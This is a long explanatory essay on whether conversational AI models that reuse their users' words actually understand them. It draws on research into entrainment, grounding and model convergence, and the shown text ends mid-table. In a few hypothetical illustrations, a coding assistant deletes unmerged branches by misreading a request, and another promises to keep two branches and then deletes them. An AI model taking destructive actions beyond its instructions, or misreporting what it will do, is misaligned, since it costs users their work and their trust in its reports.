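# Lexical mirroring and genuine comprehension in conversational AI models

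## What word mirroring is and what counts as comprehension

Conversational AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often reuse their users' words. This reuse is called lexical mirroring, whatever its cause. People do something similar with one another, and psychologists have studied the habit for decades, partly because two people who use the same word for a thing have often come to think of it in the same way. A model's reuse of a word may not imply that the model thinks of the thing as its user does.

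Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to "clean up the stale branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and merging it brings its changes into the main version. The programmer means the branches that have already been merged, but "stale" can also describe any branch that nobody has touched for a while. One assistant answers, "Sure, I'll clean up the stale branches," and deletes every branch that has sat idle since spring, including unmerged work. Another answers that it will delete the twelve merged branches and keep the other five. The second assistant interprets the request correctly though its reply shares little of the wording beyond "branches", while the first repeats the request almost word for word and misreads it.

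Mirroring did not cause the deletion. An assistant could repeat "stale branches" and then remove the right twelve, or paraphrase the request fluently and remove the wrong ones, so measuring how closely an assistant's wording matches the user's does not measure whether it understood the request.

### Some terms

In lexical entrainment, conversation partners gradually come to use the same words for the same things. A single reply that repeats a phrase from the request is mirroring, but not yet entrainment.

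Linguistic alignment is broader and covers similarity between partners' words, grammar or style. (The full phrase matters because in AI, "alignment" alone usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend.) Researchers also define alignment between speakers in different ways. In *Lexical alignment in triadic communication*, Foltz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) use "lexical alignment" to mean the adoption of a partner's words, which anyone can see in a transcript. In *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) consider two people aligned at some level when they have the same mental representation at that level. A count of shared words measures alignment in Foltz's sense but is at best weak evidence of it in Pickering and Garrod's.

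A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to refer to and think of something. The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the idea in 1996. Two colleagues have a pact if, after some back and forth, they settle on "the zombies" as their name for merged branches that keep triggering automated tests. The pact lasts as long as they need it, and a new colleague would have to ask what the name meant. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that handle both images and text, contrasts pacts with conventions, the word meanings that a whole language community knows. "Stale" causes trouble because it has two conventional meanings among programmers, and nobody in the example made a pact about which one applied.

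### Three accounts of why people converge

Pickering and Garrod explain most convergence by priming. Hearing an expression activates a mental representation, which is then easier to reuse, so the listener tends to draw on it in the next utterance. The process is largely automatic and doesn't require a theory of what the other person is thinking. It affects words, grammar and what psychologists call the situation model, a speaker's mental picture of who and what is under discussion, where, when and why. Copying at one level increases copying at others. For example, speakers copy a partner's sentence structure more when they also reuse the partner's verb. Pickering and Garrod argue that enough of this local copying also makes the two situation models more alike, without the speakers explicitly negotiating definitions.

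If they are right, a shared word is a modest sign of shared understanding, since it both reflects that understanding and helps to build it. They acknowledge that two people can both talk about John and have different Johns in mind. In *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, a reply to their paper, Branigan makes this limit more general. Partners get evidence about each other's situation models only indirectly, through language, so they can align their language fully while their situation models align only in part. The programmer and the first assistant similarly used one phrase for two different sets of branches.

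Brennan and Clark's account gives the partner a larger role. Speakers choose a term because they and this particular partner have settled on a way of seeing the thing, so a pair that has agreed on "pennyloafer" tends to keep saying it even when "shoe" would do. If a shared term reflects such a joint decision, it is much better evidence of understanding than a primed repetition. But *When conceptual pacts are broken*, a paper on how listeners interpret such expressions, allows that entrainment may come from a pact or merely from precedent, meaning that someone has already used this expression for this object. The assistant's echo of "stale branches" is even weaker evidence, because it comes in the first reply to the first message, before the two could agree on anything. A pact would have needed something like a proposal ("by stale, do you mean merged?") and a yes.

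Mirroring also has a social explanation. In the tradition that Howard Giles began in the 1970s, speakers move toward a partner's way of talking to win approval or reduce the distance between them, and away from it to mark a difference. Foltz and colleagues review findings that loosely fit this explanation. How far people copied a speaker's grammar varied with how standard they found the speaker's accent and how similar to the speaker they felt, and people reused the words of a supposed professor marginally more than those of a supposed fellow student. The same review reports that people reuse a partner's words more when they believe the partner is a computer, and more with a computer they think less capable. They probably do this to stick to words the machine has already shown it can handle, more than out of courtesy.

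Of the three accounts, accommodation implies the least about understanding. A patient can pick up "idiopathic" from a doctor out of deference without knowing what it means. The three accounts are compatible, and a transcript rarely shows which process produced a given repetition. Pickering and Garrod themselves allow for deliberate strategies, which speakers use when automatic alignment fails.

All three accounts describe people, and a language model produces words differently. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so the user's request is part of the input for every word of the reply. A pretrained model has learned from a very large body of text only to predict how text continues, and it may well follow a request with more requests. An instruction-tuned model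 is a pretrained model trained further to follow instructions and converse.

Zeng and colleagues argue that training text captures the regularities of conventional word meaning but not the pacts that a model and its user have yet to make. Any pact with this user about "stale" would have to form within the conversation.

### Grounding, and what counts as evidence of understanding

Whatever makes partners converge, a speaker still has to judge whether the other person has understood. Clark and Schaefer (1989) built a theory around this problem in *Contributing to Discourse*. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner then has to give some evidence of having understood it. Only when both believe that the partner has understood does the content join their common ground, the things they take each other to know. The process of reaching this shared belief is called grounding.

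*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) sets the standard as understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so understanding need not be perfect, and how much is needed depends on the stakes. Clark and Schaefer expect more demanding purposes to require more evidence of understanding. For example, a loose reading can be good enough for a request to suggest branch names, but not for a request to delete branches.

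Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener might be in for any piece of an utterance: not noticing it, noticing it without catching the words, hearing the words correctly, or understanding what the speaker meant by them. In the stale-branches error, the assistant reaches the third state without reaching the fourth.

Clark and Schaefer then list five kinds of evidence a partner can give and rank them roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the branches.

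| Kind of evidence | What the partner does | What it might look like from a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps attending, with no sign of trouble | No close equivalent in a text chat |
| Relevant next contribution | Starts on whatever should come next | Produces a list of merged branches |
| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" | "Got it." |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean, as in a paraphrase | "I'll delete the twelve merged branches and keep the other five." |
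| Display | Repeats some or all of the speaker's words | "Sure, I'll clean up the stale branches." |

Verbatim repetition ranks highest, which seems to count against the claim that the second assistant gave better evidence than the first. But Clark and Schaefer also say, in introducing the list, that a paraphrase shows what the partner understood, while a repetition shows what the partner heard. It is hard to see how repetition could then generally be the stronger evidence of understanding. Traum makes this objection in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, writing that there is little evidence for the ordering and that demonstration is usually stronger than display because it shows some understanding as well as perception. Traum's own model drops the ranking and treats material as either grounded or not, which Traum concedes is an oversimplification.

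Traum seems right about repetition and paraphrase, except when the exact words are what the listener needs to get right. Clark and Schaefer's example of display is a library call number: one speaker gives "F six two", the other says it back, and the first confirms. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they had just received more than 70% of the time. Only a verbatim repeat would be useful there. Clark and Brennan describe a different technique for establishing which person or thing someone has in mind. One speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", and the partner offers another description, Joe Wright, for the first to confirm. The new description is useful because it could have been wrong in a way the speaker would notice. If the programmer had dictated the exact name of a branch to keep, an echo would have been the best reply.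 But "stale branches" was a description, and the programmer needed to know which branches it had been taken to mean.

A repetition can be evidence against understanding. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?" On their reading, she heard the phrase clearly but repeated it because she had not understood it. In *Phonetic and sequential differences of other-repetitions in repair initiation*, Walker and Benjamin (2017) studied repetitions that begin a repair, the process of signalling and correcting a misunderstanding. They found two types, which differ in sound and in which part of the earlier turn the speaker repeats. Listeners treat the two types as claiming different depths of understanding. Typed text has no intonation, so a user reading a model's echo lacks one of the cues that distinguish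 a puzzled repetition from a confident one.

The other good evidence of comprehension is a relevant next turn. Clark and Brennan call the start of such a turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence", and even a wrong answer is informative because it can expose a misunderstanding. In one of Clark and Schaefer's conversations, a speaker asked who evaluates a property, and the partner answered that the surveyor does. This exposed the misreading, so the first speaker explained in the next turn that the question was about who sets the asking price, and the partner tried again. If the partner had said only "ah, who evaluates the property", both could have gone on believing that they understood each other.

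Not every next step is equally telling. Traum proposes a test: would this response have been just as appropriate if the earlier utterance had never occurred? If so, it is weak evidence at best, since the partner may simply be oblivious. A short answer that would make no sense without the question is very strong evidence. The same test extends from whether a request registered at all to how the partner took it. "Sure, I'll clean up the stale branches" is an equally good reply whether stale means merged, idle or badly named. "I'll delete the twelve merged branches and keep the other five" fits one reading, and a programmer who had meant another would stop the assistant before it deleted anything. (A short probability calculation makes the difference exact.)

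### A working definition of comprehension

From here on, comprehension means identifying what the user means, acting on it within the stated constraints, and updating when corrected. This definition is functional, in that it concerns what a model does. It follows the grounding theorists in requiring understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand.

A model can meet part of this standard and fail the rest. The second assistant's reply shows that it identified the right branches, but not that it will act correctly. The assistant might announce twelve deletions and carry out thirteen. It might ignore an earlier instruction to leave the release branches alone. Or the programmer might add that two of the twelve should stay until Friday, and the assistant might mirror the correction by answering "understood, those two stay until Friday" and then delete them anyway.

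Some philosophers would say that a system could pass every such test and still understand nothing. In the best-known argument for this view, published in 1980, John Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside take the answers for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding either. On that view, an assistant that always deletes the right branches has still only manipulated symbols. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the person inside it, and that if a system copes with rewordings, exceptions and corrections as well as someone who understood would, it is unclear what it still lacks. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still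 know no Chinese, and philosophers have not settled the matter. The functional definition does not settle it either. In its favour, research on people faces the same restriction, since psycholinguists, as Zeng and colleagues note, cannot read the minds of those they study and have to work from observable behaviour. But even in people, behaviour may not fully establish what was understood. Pickering and Garrod grant that two people with different situation models could in principle communicate successfully, and that it would then be unclear whether they had understood the same thing. A reader who sides with Searle can take "comprehension" to mean "behaving as if it comprehends" without changing the test results.

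## What studies of human dialogue show about shared wording and shared understanding

Much of the evidence that shared wording accompanies shared understanding comes from laboratory games in which two people have to talk about things that have no agreed names. These games let experimenters check understanding against evidence other than the talk itself, such as which card the listener picked or where in a maze the speaker was standing.

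### Games in which partners' wording converges

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated pairs of Stanford students on either side of an opaque screen. The students had identical sets of twelve cards, each showing a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in the same order by talking to the director. They played six rounds, with a new order each time.

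One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Across all eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The error rate was only 2%, so the short phrases were enough to identify the figures.

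Descriptions got shorter within a round partly because of elimination, since the last of twelve cards hardly needs describing. But elimination helps just as much in round six as in round one, and descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each card placed in the first round and by only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs had come to rely on descriptions both partners had already accepted. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because an eight-word description can't keep losing 4.6 words a card. They also cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if the listener could answer back.

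In this classic demonstration of partners settling on shared words, matchers often accepted a description with just "okay". Exchanges in which the director named the figure once and the matcher accepted it rose from 18% of placements in round one to 84% in round six, the last. Some matchers did echo a description to confirm it, as in "Dancer, okay". Others repeated the main part with rising intonation ("Putting a shoe on?") to ask for more help. These questioning echoes fell from 15% of placements in round one to 1% in round six, so they were most common when the partners understood each other least.

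In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of players move markers through the same maze in a computer game. The players sat in separate rooms, and neither could see the other's position. Gates blocked some paths. To open them, a player had to guide the partner onto a switch that only the first player could see, so the players constantly had to say where they were. Over 56 games, 29 pairs of Glasgow students produced 1,396 descriptions of locations.

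The players did this in four main ways. They could describe a route ("go two along and two up"), count along a line ("third row two along"), use coordinates ("C 4") or pick out a shape, such as a rectangle, and place themselves within it. Garrod and Anderson compared the partners' main methods in the 20 pairs who played a first and second game together. Ten pairs shared a main method in the first game, and 19 did in the second. If the players had chosen independently, about six pairs would have matched.

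Players rarely arrived at a shared way of describing things by discussing it. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games, usually after many descriptions, and the agreed method then fitted just 59% of the later descriptions in that game. They explain that speakers phrase a description using whatever scheme they needed to understand their partner's last one. Doing so saves effort, and the explanation anticipates the priming account that Garrod later developed with Pickering.

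It also leaves room for undetected mistakes. A player who can make sense of a partner's description assumes that they share a scheme, which may be wrong. Garrod and Anderson point out that the centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" from whichever corner one starts counting. Two players counting from opposite corners would agree about the centre and discover the problem only when one of them moved to B 2. In one real game, both players said "row", but one meant the horizontal lines and the other the vertical ones, until the first adopted the second's meaning. *The Challenge of Dialogue* opens with another maze-game extract, in which the players have different locations in mind for seven turns. A worried question then reveals the confusion, and by the twelfth turn they appear to share both the location and the words for it.

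The games don't show whether speakers keep a term because of the partner or because it is fresh in memory. Brennan and Clark tested this in 1996 by changing the partner. Speakers adopted a term like "pennyloafer" when they had to tell three kinds of shoe apart, and often kept it when only one shoe was left. According to a summary of the experiment by Foltz and colleagues, speakers were more likely to keep the term with the old partner than with a new one. A fresh memory alone would not produce that difference, since speakers had used the term just as recently in both cases.

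Listeners also associate terms with particular partners. Foltz and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which a partner repeatedly called an object "the shiny cylinder". Listeners were slower to look at the object when that partner switched to "the silver pipe" than when a newcomer used the new name. Both names fit the object, so the delay seems to come from the partner dropping the name they had been using.

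Speakers can easily be led to drop a partner's word. Foltz and colleagues had 40 pairs of German speakers play a matching game in which a voice over headphones told the director which picture came next. If the director's partner had earlier called a picture a "jug", the voice might call it a "pitcher", and directors overwhelmingly then said "pitcher" to that partner. They kept the partner's word more often for tangrams, where a new name is more likely to confuse. Speakers may use the most available word unless doing so threatens the task. The result limits the view that partners form pacts about what to call things, but doesn't refute it, because directors may reasonably have treated the voice as an authority on the pictures' names.

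### Does more overlap mean more success?

Nearly everyone in the tangram task succeeded, so the task cannot show whether pairs who share more wording do better. *Predicting Success in Dialogue* (Reitter and Moore, 2007) uses the Map Task, a collection of 128 recorded conversations with a wider range of outcomes. One person describes a route across a map of an imaginary landscape, and the other draws it on a slightly different map. The area between the intended and drawn routes measures the pair's error.

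Reitter and Moore counted how often phrases and grammatical rules recurred in each conversation, and trained a statistical model to predict the area from these counts. The table shows the share of the variation in success that the model could predict. For whole conversations, the model also used the conversation's length.

| Information available to the model | Whole conversation | First five minutes |
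|---|---|---|
| Repetition of words and grammar | 17% | 14% |
| Repetition of words only | 15% | 6% |
| Repetition of grammar only | 9% | 7% |
| Length only | 9% | Not tested |
| None (always guesses the average) | 1% | 1% |

Repetition is therefore a modest predictor. Over a whole conversation, it adds eight percentage points to what length already predicts, and most of that gain comes from repeated words. The five-minute result is more useful, since a call centre could use such a warning to change its approach before a conversation fails.

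The repetition is harder to interpret. Reitter and Moore counted a phrase as repeated if either speaker had used it earlier in the conversation, so their measure combines mirroring with speakers repeating themselves. The landmarks on the maps also had printed labels, and two people reading the same label will use the same word without influencing each other. Understanding may also lead to repetition, so pairs may repeat more because they already understand each other.

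Reitter and Moore also checked whether quick, automatic copying explains the link, as Pickering and Garrod's account might suggest. If it does, speakers should be most likely to reuse a sentence structure within seconds of hearing it, and less likely as time passes. Speakers did show this pattern, but it was no stronger in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones, and Reitter and Moore attribute the useful repetition to slower adaptation over the conversation. In *Temporal effects of alignment in text-based, task-oriented discourse*, Foltz, Gaspers and colleagues found that partners typing to each other aligned on both words and grammar, but only their alignment on words grew over time, and only that was linked to how quickly they finished.

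In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues asked which words have to match when people work together. Pairs made joint judgements about faint visual displays, talking them over when they disagreed. They adapted to each other's language a great deal, but general linguistic alignment did not improve their joint performance. Performance correlated strongly with alignment on task-relevant words, in this case those each person used to say how confident they were.

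This makes sense given the task. If "fairly sure" means the same thing to both partners, they can go with whoever is surer. If one says "fairly sure" where the other would say "I think I saw something", they may choose the wrong person's answer, however many other words they share. The evidence is again a correlation, and pairs who are good at the task may find it easier to settle on a shared scale of confidence. Still, it is a reason to expect a total count of shared words to predict little about success, since most of those words don't affect the outcome.

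### Measuring against chance

Any count of shared wording needs a baseline, because two people will use some of the same words even if neither influences the other. They speak the same language and usually talk about the same thing.

Suppose two speakers each use a certain sentence structure in 40% of their turns and pay no attention to how the other speaks. After one uses it, the other's next turn will contain it about 40% of the time. A match in 38% of such turns would therefore be slightly less than chance would produce, but a researcher might report it as a lot of copying.

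To test whether partners converge only because they share a task, Garrod and Anderson compared real partners in the maze study with players who never spoke to each other. They ranked the four types of description by how often each player used them, then measured how far apart two players' rankings were, with 0 for identical rankings and 5 as the average for unrelated ones. Real partners differed by 1.87 in the first game and 1.6 in the second, while players from different pairs differed by 4.1 and 4.6. Partners therefore converged much more than a shared task alone would explain.

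In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Patrick Healey, Matthew Purver and Christine Howes (2014) found that people in everyday conversation repeated each other's grammatical constructions less than chance would predict. They compared real exchanges from two large collections of unscripted talk with artificial ones that combined speakers from different conversations. Such an artificial pair is called a pseudo-dyad, and researchers now build them from conversations with AI models too. The finding emerged after they separated the repetition of grammar from the repetition of words, because anyone who repeats a phrase also repeats its structure.

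Healey and colleagues suggest that the demands of responding outweigh any priming. A useful reply tends to add something or answer a question, and it often needs a different structure from the previous turn. For example, a reply to "Where did you leave the keys?" might be "on the fridge", which repeats neither the question's content words nor its grammar.

This finding may be compatible with the priming that Reitter and Moore detected, because the two teams used different baselines. Reitter and Moore measured whether repetition fades by comparing the seconds just after a structure with later moments in the same conversation. Healey and colleagues compared whole conversations with artificial ones to test whether partners end up matching more than strangers do. Repetition could rise briefly after a structure without rising enough to produce overall convergence. The setting may also matter,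 since Reitter and Moore report that their earlier work found more grammatical priming in the Map Task than in casual telephone calls, though the speakers and topics also differed.

Comparing overlap with chance therefore gives different results for different kinds of overlap. Partners who have to solve a shared problem converge on descriptions well beyond chance, but grammatical copying that looks obvious in a transcript of ordinary talk can turn out to be no more common than chance would predict.

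### How people talk to machines

People also adopt the words of computers, and did so long before language models. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, noted that people often took up a system's terms in speech and in text. Designers saw this as useful because different users call the same thing by many names, and an early system could recognise only a few of them.

In 2011, Holly Branigan and colleagues tested whether people's copying of a computer's wording depends on what they believe about the computer. Participants named pictures with an unseen partner who sometimes used an unusual but acceptable name. Some believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer, described as either basic or advanced. According to the review by Foltz and colleagues, participants copied the partner more when they believed it was a computer than when they believed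 it was a person, and most when they believed the computer was basic. Simple priming cannot explain these differences, because the partner behaved the same way in every case.

Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, went further by varying what the machine could understand. In their study, 120 students in San Diego took turns with a simulated agent to order supplies from a picture catalogue. Each test picture had a common name and a less common one, such as "couch" and "sofa", and the agent always used the less common one. Each participant later had to order the same item. A control group, which never saw the agent's names, used the less common word 21.7% of the time.

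Participants who had seen the agent's word used it 66.5% of the time even when the agent also understood the common name, about 45 percentage points more than those who had not seen it. The rate was 72.2% when the agent understood the common name a random half of the time, and 76.4% when it understood only its own word. Of the differences among these three rates, only the one between 66.5% and 76.4% was statistically significant. Having to use the agent's word therefore added about 10 points to the effect of seeing it. Participants adapted almost at once, with no detectable change over the session.

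Ostrand and colleagues think that people expected the agent to be limited and chose the safe word from the start. They argue against pure priming on the grounds that about seven other items came between seeing a word and needing it, and that priming would have been equal in all three conditions. This argument works for the 10-point difference but is less convincing for the other 45 points, since the experiment had no human partner to compare with and words can stay available for more than a few turns. Even the most capable version of the agent rejected any third name, such as "loveseat", so those participants also had some reason to choose the safe word.

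The agent shows how little shared wording can require. It was a survey form that searched whatever the participant typed for an expected string of letters, so "a sofa for the team" counted as a request for a sofa. The participant and the agent then used the same word, and the right item appeared on the screen. A transcript would look much like one between two people who had settled on a name for a piece of furniture.

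Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie (2014), in *Do (and say) as I say*, studied longer exchanges in a simulated human–computer setting. Each side influenced the other's wording, and the vocabulary in use gradually shrank and stabilised. When either side made an error, alignment broke down for a while and users introduced new words, which is sensible if they thought the old ones had failed. Users also rated interactions with lower alignment as less successful. But errors could cause both the lower ratings and the new words, so it doesn't follow that a system would improve its results by copying its users more.

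### Being mirrored by a person

If people like partners who echo them, mirroring could win goodwill whether or not it comes with understanding. The best-known evidence is *Mimicry for Money*, by Rick van Baaren and colleagues (2003), in which a waitress in a Dutch restaurant repeated half her customers' orders word for word and avoided doing so with the rest. She got larger tips from the customers whose orders she repeated. In a second experiment, the researchers first recorded her usual tips and found that repeating orders raised tips above that level.

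Van Baaren and colleagues interpret this as evidence that mimicry makes people more generous. A plainer explanation is that exact repetition reassures customers that they will get what they ordered. As with the library call number, repeating the words is the right check here. We can't tell from the tips whether customers liked being imitated or liked knowing that the waitress had the order right.

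Schoot, Heyselaar and colleagues (2016), in *Does Syntactic Alignment Effectively Influence How Speakers Are Perceived by Their Conversation Partner?*, tested whether copying a partner's sentence form changes how likeable that partner finds the speaker. Pairs of Dutch strangers took turns describing photographs. One partner read out sentences printed on cards. Half of the relevant sentences were active ("the man kisses the woman") and half were passive ("the woman is kissed by the man"). The other partner was free to use either form. The partner who read the sentences rated the other's likeability before and after the task.

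In the first study, with 59 pairs, speakers who copied their partner more dropped in that partner's ratings. A second study, in which speakers knew they would be evaluated and were told to make a good impression, did not reproduce this. Wanting to impress the partner did not change how much speakers copied in either study. Schoot and colleagues conclude that there is no convincing evidence of a reliable link between this kind of alignment and likeability.

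The two lines of work may not conflict. A customer can easily notice a waitress repeating an order, but few people notice whether a partner's last sentence was passive. The restaurant customers also had a practical interest in exact repetition, unlike the people sorting photographs. Tips and likeability ratings are at best indirect measures of whether someone feels understood.

### From people to language models

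"The ice skater" is good evidence of understanding in round six of the tangram game because, over the first five rounds, the pair tried longer descriptions, fixed the ones that failed and repeatedly found the right card among similar ones. An assistant's first reply has no such history. The human results give some reason to trust a shared term later in a conversation, if the model has used it to pick out the right thing several times, including when a plausible misreading would have led to something else.

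Brennan and Clark's partner test needs to be adapted for a model. A person who stops using "pennyloafer" with a new partner still remembers the word and has chosen a different one. A model in a fresh conversation, with no stored memory of the old one, has no record of the term, so the same change of wording would not show whether it had formed a pact. A closer test would keep the earlier exchange in the model's input and then introduce a second user who had not taken part in it.

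The findings about how people treat machines should carry over more directly, because the users are still people. They probably still pick up an assistant's terms, but how strongly they do so today is less certain, since much of the earlier copying seems to have come from low expectations of the machine, and current assistants have no trouble with "couch". This copying makes chat logs harder to interpret. When a user and a model both use the term "stale branches", either may have copied it from the other, and only a record of who used it first can show which.

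## How much models mirror their users in transcripts and chat logs

Researchers can measure mirroring in chat logs in several ways, and the choice of measure matters. Researchers who analysed the same collection of ChatGPT conversations have disagreed about whether ChatGPT matches its users more or less than people match each other.

### Three measures

Language style matching compares how often two speakers use function words such as articles, pronouns and negations. If one class of words makes up a share a of one speaker's words and a share b of the other's, the score for that class is

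1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

For example, if 10% of a user's words are articles and 6% of a model's are, the pair scores 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Researchers usually average the scores for eight or nine word classes. Swapping the speakers doesn't change the score, so it can't show who adapted to whom, or whether either did. The formula is also erratic for rare words. If one speaker writes a single "not" and the other uses no negations, they score 0 for that class, but two speakers who never use a negation count as a perfect match.

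Directed convergence measures how one speaker responds to the other. For a given word, the model's score is

P(reply has the word | user used it) − P(reply has the word)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies and 160 of them contain "file". In 100 cases the user had just written "file", and 60 of those replies contain it. The score is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44. Subtracting the overall rate accounts for words that appear in many replies anyway. A score of zero would mean that the user's choice of word made no difference. Swapping the roles gives a separate score for the user.

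Token novelty is the share of distinct words in a reply that did not appear in the previous turn, so lower novelty means more mirroring. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) report this measure in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, but their printed formula divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the reply, which appears to give the overlap, or one minus the novelty. Their tables make sense only as novelty, because a line from an unrelated conversation scores higher than the real reply.

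Novelty correctly ranks the two assistants' replies in the stale-branches example for mirroring. "Sure, I'll clean up the stale branches" has seven distinct words, and five of them come from the request, so its novelty is 0.29. "I'll delete the twelve merged branches and keep the other five" has ten, and only "the" and "branches" come from the request, so its novelty is 0.80.

### Models standing in for people

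Having a model and a person reply to the same message helps show whether the model mirrors more than the person would. Blevins and colleagues did this by replacing one speaker with a model in written or transcribed conversations between two people. The conversations came from DailyDialog (short everyday conversations for English learners), a set of film scripts, and interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. The model read at least the first five turns and then wrote one speaker's lines for the rest of the conversation. In one case, a hotel guest has ordered breakfast and the clerk asks when to bring it. The original guest replies "About seven thirty. By the way", and a small model replies "At 7:30 AM."

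The study tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes each, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for a total of sixteen models. It compared each reply with the human speaker's original line and with a line drawn at random from the same collection. The random line serves as a chance baseline, like a pseudo-dyad.

The table gives results for all words and for proper nouns (names of people, places and so on). Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest results from eight models.

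| Source of the reply | New words: everyday | New words: film | New words: radio | Repeated names: everyday | Repeated names: film | Repeated names: radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | 76% | 76% | 59% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 26% |
| Random line | 79% | 79% | 59% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
| Pretrained models | 66–69% | 64–68% | 44–52% | 1.4–2.2% | 2.8–3.9% | 11–14% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 70–76% | 67–73% | 57–68% | 3.7–6.7% | 5.6–10.2% | 15–27% |

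The original speakers shared only slightly more words with their partners than a random line did, so most of the overlap in these conversations comes from common English words. Models usually shared more. In 38 of 48 comparisons (sixteen models on three collections), the model's replies had significantly fewer new words than the human's. This is over-convergence, in which a model mirrors its partner more than people do in a comparable conversation.

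Instruction-tuned models repeated fewer of their partner's words overall than pretrained models did, but they repeated more names, so a single figure for mirroring would hide the difference. On overall repetition, three of the Gemma models were indistinguishable from people in the everyday conversations. Tuned models repeated names at twice the human rate or more in the everyday and film conversations. In the radio interviews, people repeated names so often that most models repeated fewer than they did.

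The results for function words partly reflect the erratic formula. Pretrained models seemed to over-converge on quantifiers such as "some" and "many", but Blevins and colleagues found that the largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people whether or not the partner had just used one. Most turns contain no quantifier, so a model that rarely writes one will often match its partner without adapting. Tuned Gemma models showed the reverse problem with conjunctions. When its partner said where the medicine was, the largest one answered "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?", while its pretrained version said "Thank you." The extra "and" lowered the tuned model's measured match with the partner.

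The abstract also says that larger models converge less than smaller ones. The trend does point that way on most measures, but none of the correlations with size was statistically significant, and each used only eight models. (The results for reply length are best left aside, because the printed scores for the radio interviews are identical to those for the films.)

This design has limitations. The other speaker's lines were already fixed, so nobody reacted to what the model wrote. The models were also continuing a script rather than answering a user, so they had a character's earlier lines to match, which an assistant in a new chat does not have. When Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first line with all the earlier turns, the model's style tended to match the lines of the character it had taken over more than those of the character's partner, as people's own lines do.

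### Grammar, and how much a reply contains

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) later used the same DailyDialog replies to study grammar. She used a parser to break each turn into grammatical rules, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun. At 1,901 points in the conversations, she then checked how many of the rules in a human turn reappeared in the next reply.

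Instruction-tuned models reused between 19% and 26% of the grammar rules, and pretrained models between 14% and 17%. All eight tuned models reused more than the people they replaced, but only four of the pretrained models clearly did. Instruction tuning may therefore teach models to copy grammar.

But the tuned models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns from other conversations, which the models had never seen, because their replies contained more grammar. A full question, for example, can repeat more rules than "Thank you" can. When Eberstadt held constant the number of different rules in a reply, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for a pretrained model. After this adjustment, every pretrained model reused rules more than humans did, with roughly twice the odds or more, but only five of the eight tuned models exceeded the human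 replies.

Total overlap is the better measure of how much mirroring a user sees, since the user reads the whole reply, while the adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether a model tends to copy. The adjusted figure still includes some overlap that comes from the topic, because a reply shares its subject with the previous turn and some constructions are more common with certain subjects.

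Eberstadt also found that replies from all sixteen models were closer to the previous turn than the human replies were, in both wording and meaning. Her wording measure gives more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. On that measure, tuning increased similarity in four pairs of models and reduced it in the other four, which fits the earlier finding that tuned models repeat fewer words but more names. She had no unrelated turns to compare with here, so these two results could come entirely from models staying closer to the topic.

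*The Mirror Effect* (Acevedo Diaz, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) also lacks a baseline from unrelated pairs of turns. It reports that conversational AI shares under 5% of its content words with the user but 67% of its grammar, and argues that this grammatical mirroring makes users feel that the AI empathises with them. The grammar score compares the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in two turns. Any two English sentences will be fairly similar in this respect, so without the baseline we can't tell whether 67% is high.

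A more basic problem is that people appear to have written both sides of the conversations. The conversations come from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset published in 2019, and Acevedo Diaz and colleagues name no AI system that wrote the replies. If people did write both sides, the figures describe how people respond to each other's emotional stories and should not count towards an estimate of how much models mirror their users.

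### ChatGPT and its users

A follow-up, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), avoids the problem of fixed scripts by using real chats from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share with researchers in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and computed directed convergence separately for ChatGPT and for its users. For comparison, she computed it for people in DailyDialog and in an online forum where volunteers gave technical support for Ubuntu, an operating system.

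For nouns, she used the 100 most frequent in each collection. For most languages, she kept only nouns with at least one listed synonym, so that using the noun would reflect a choice. The English results were as follows.

| Speaker | Nouns | Function words (average) | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
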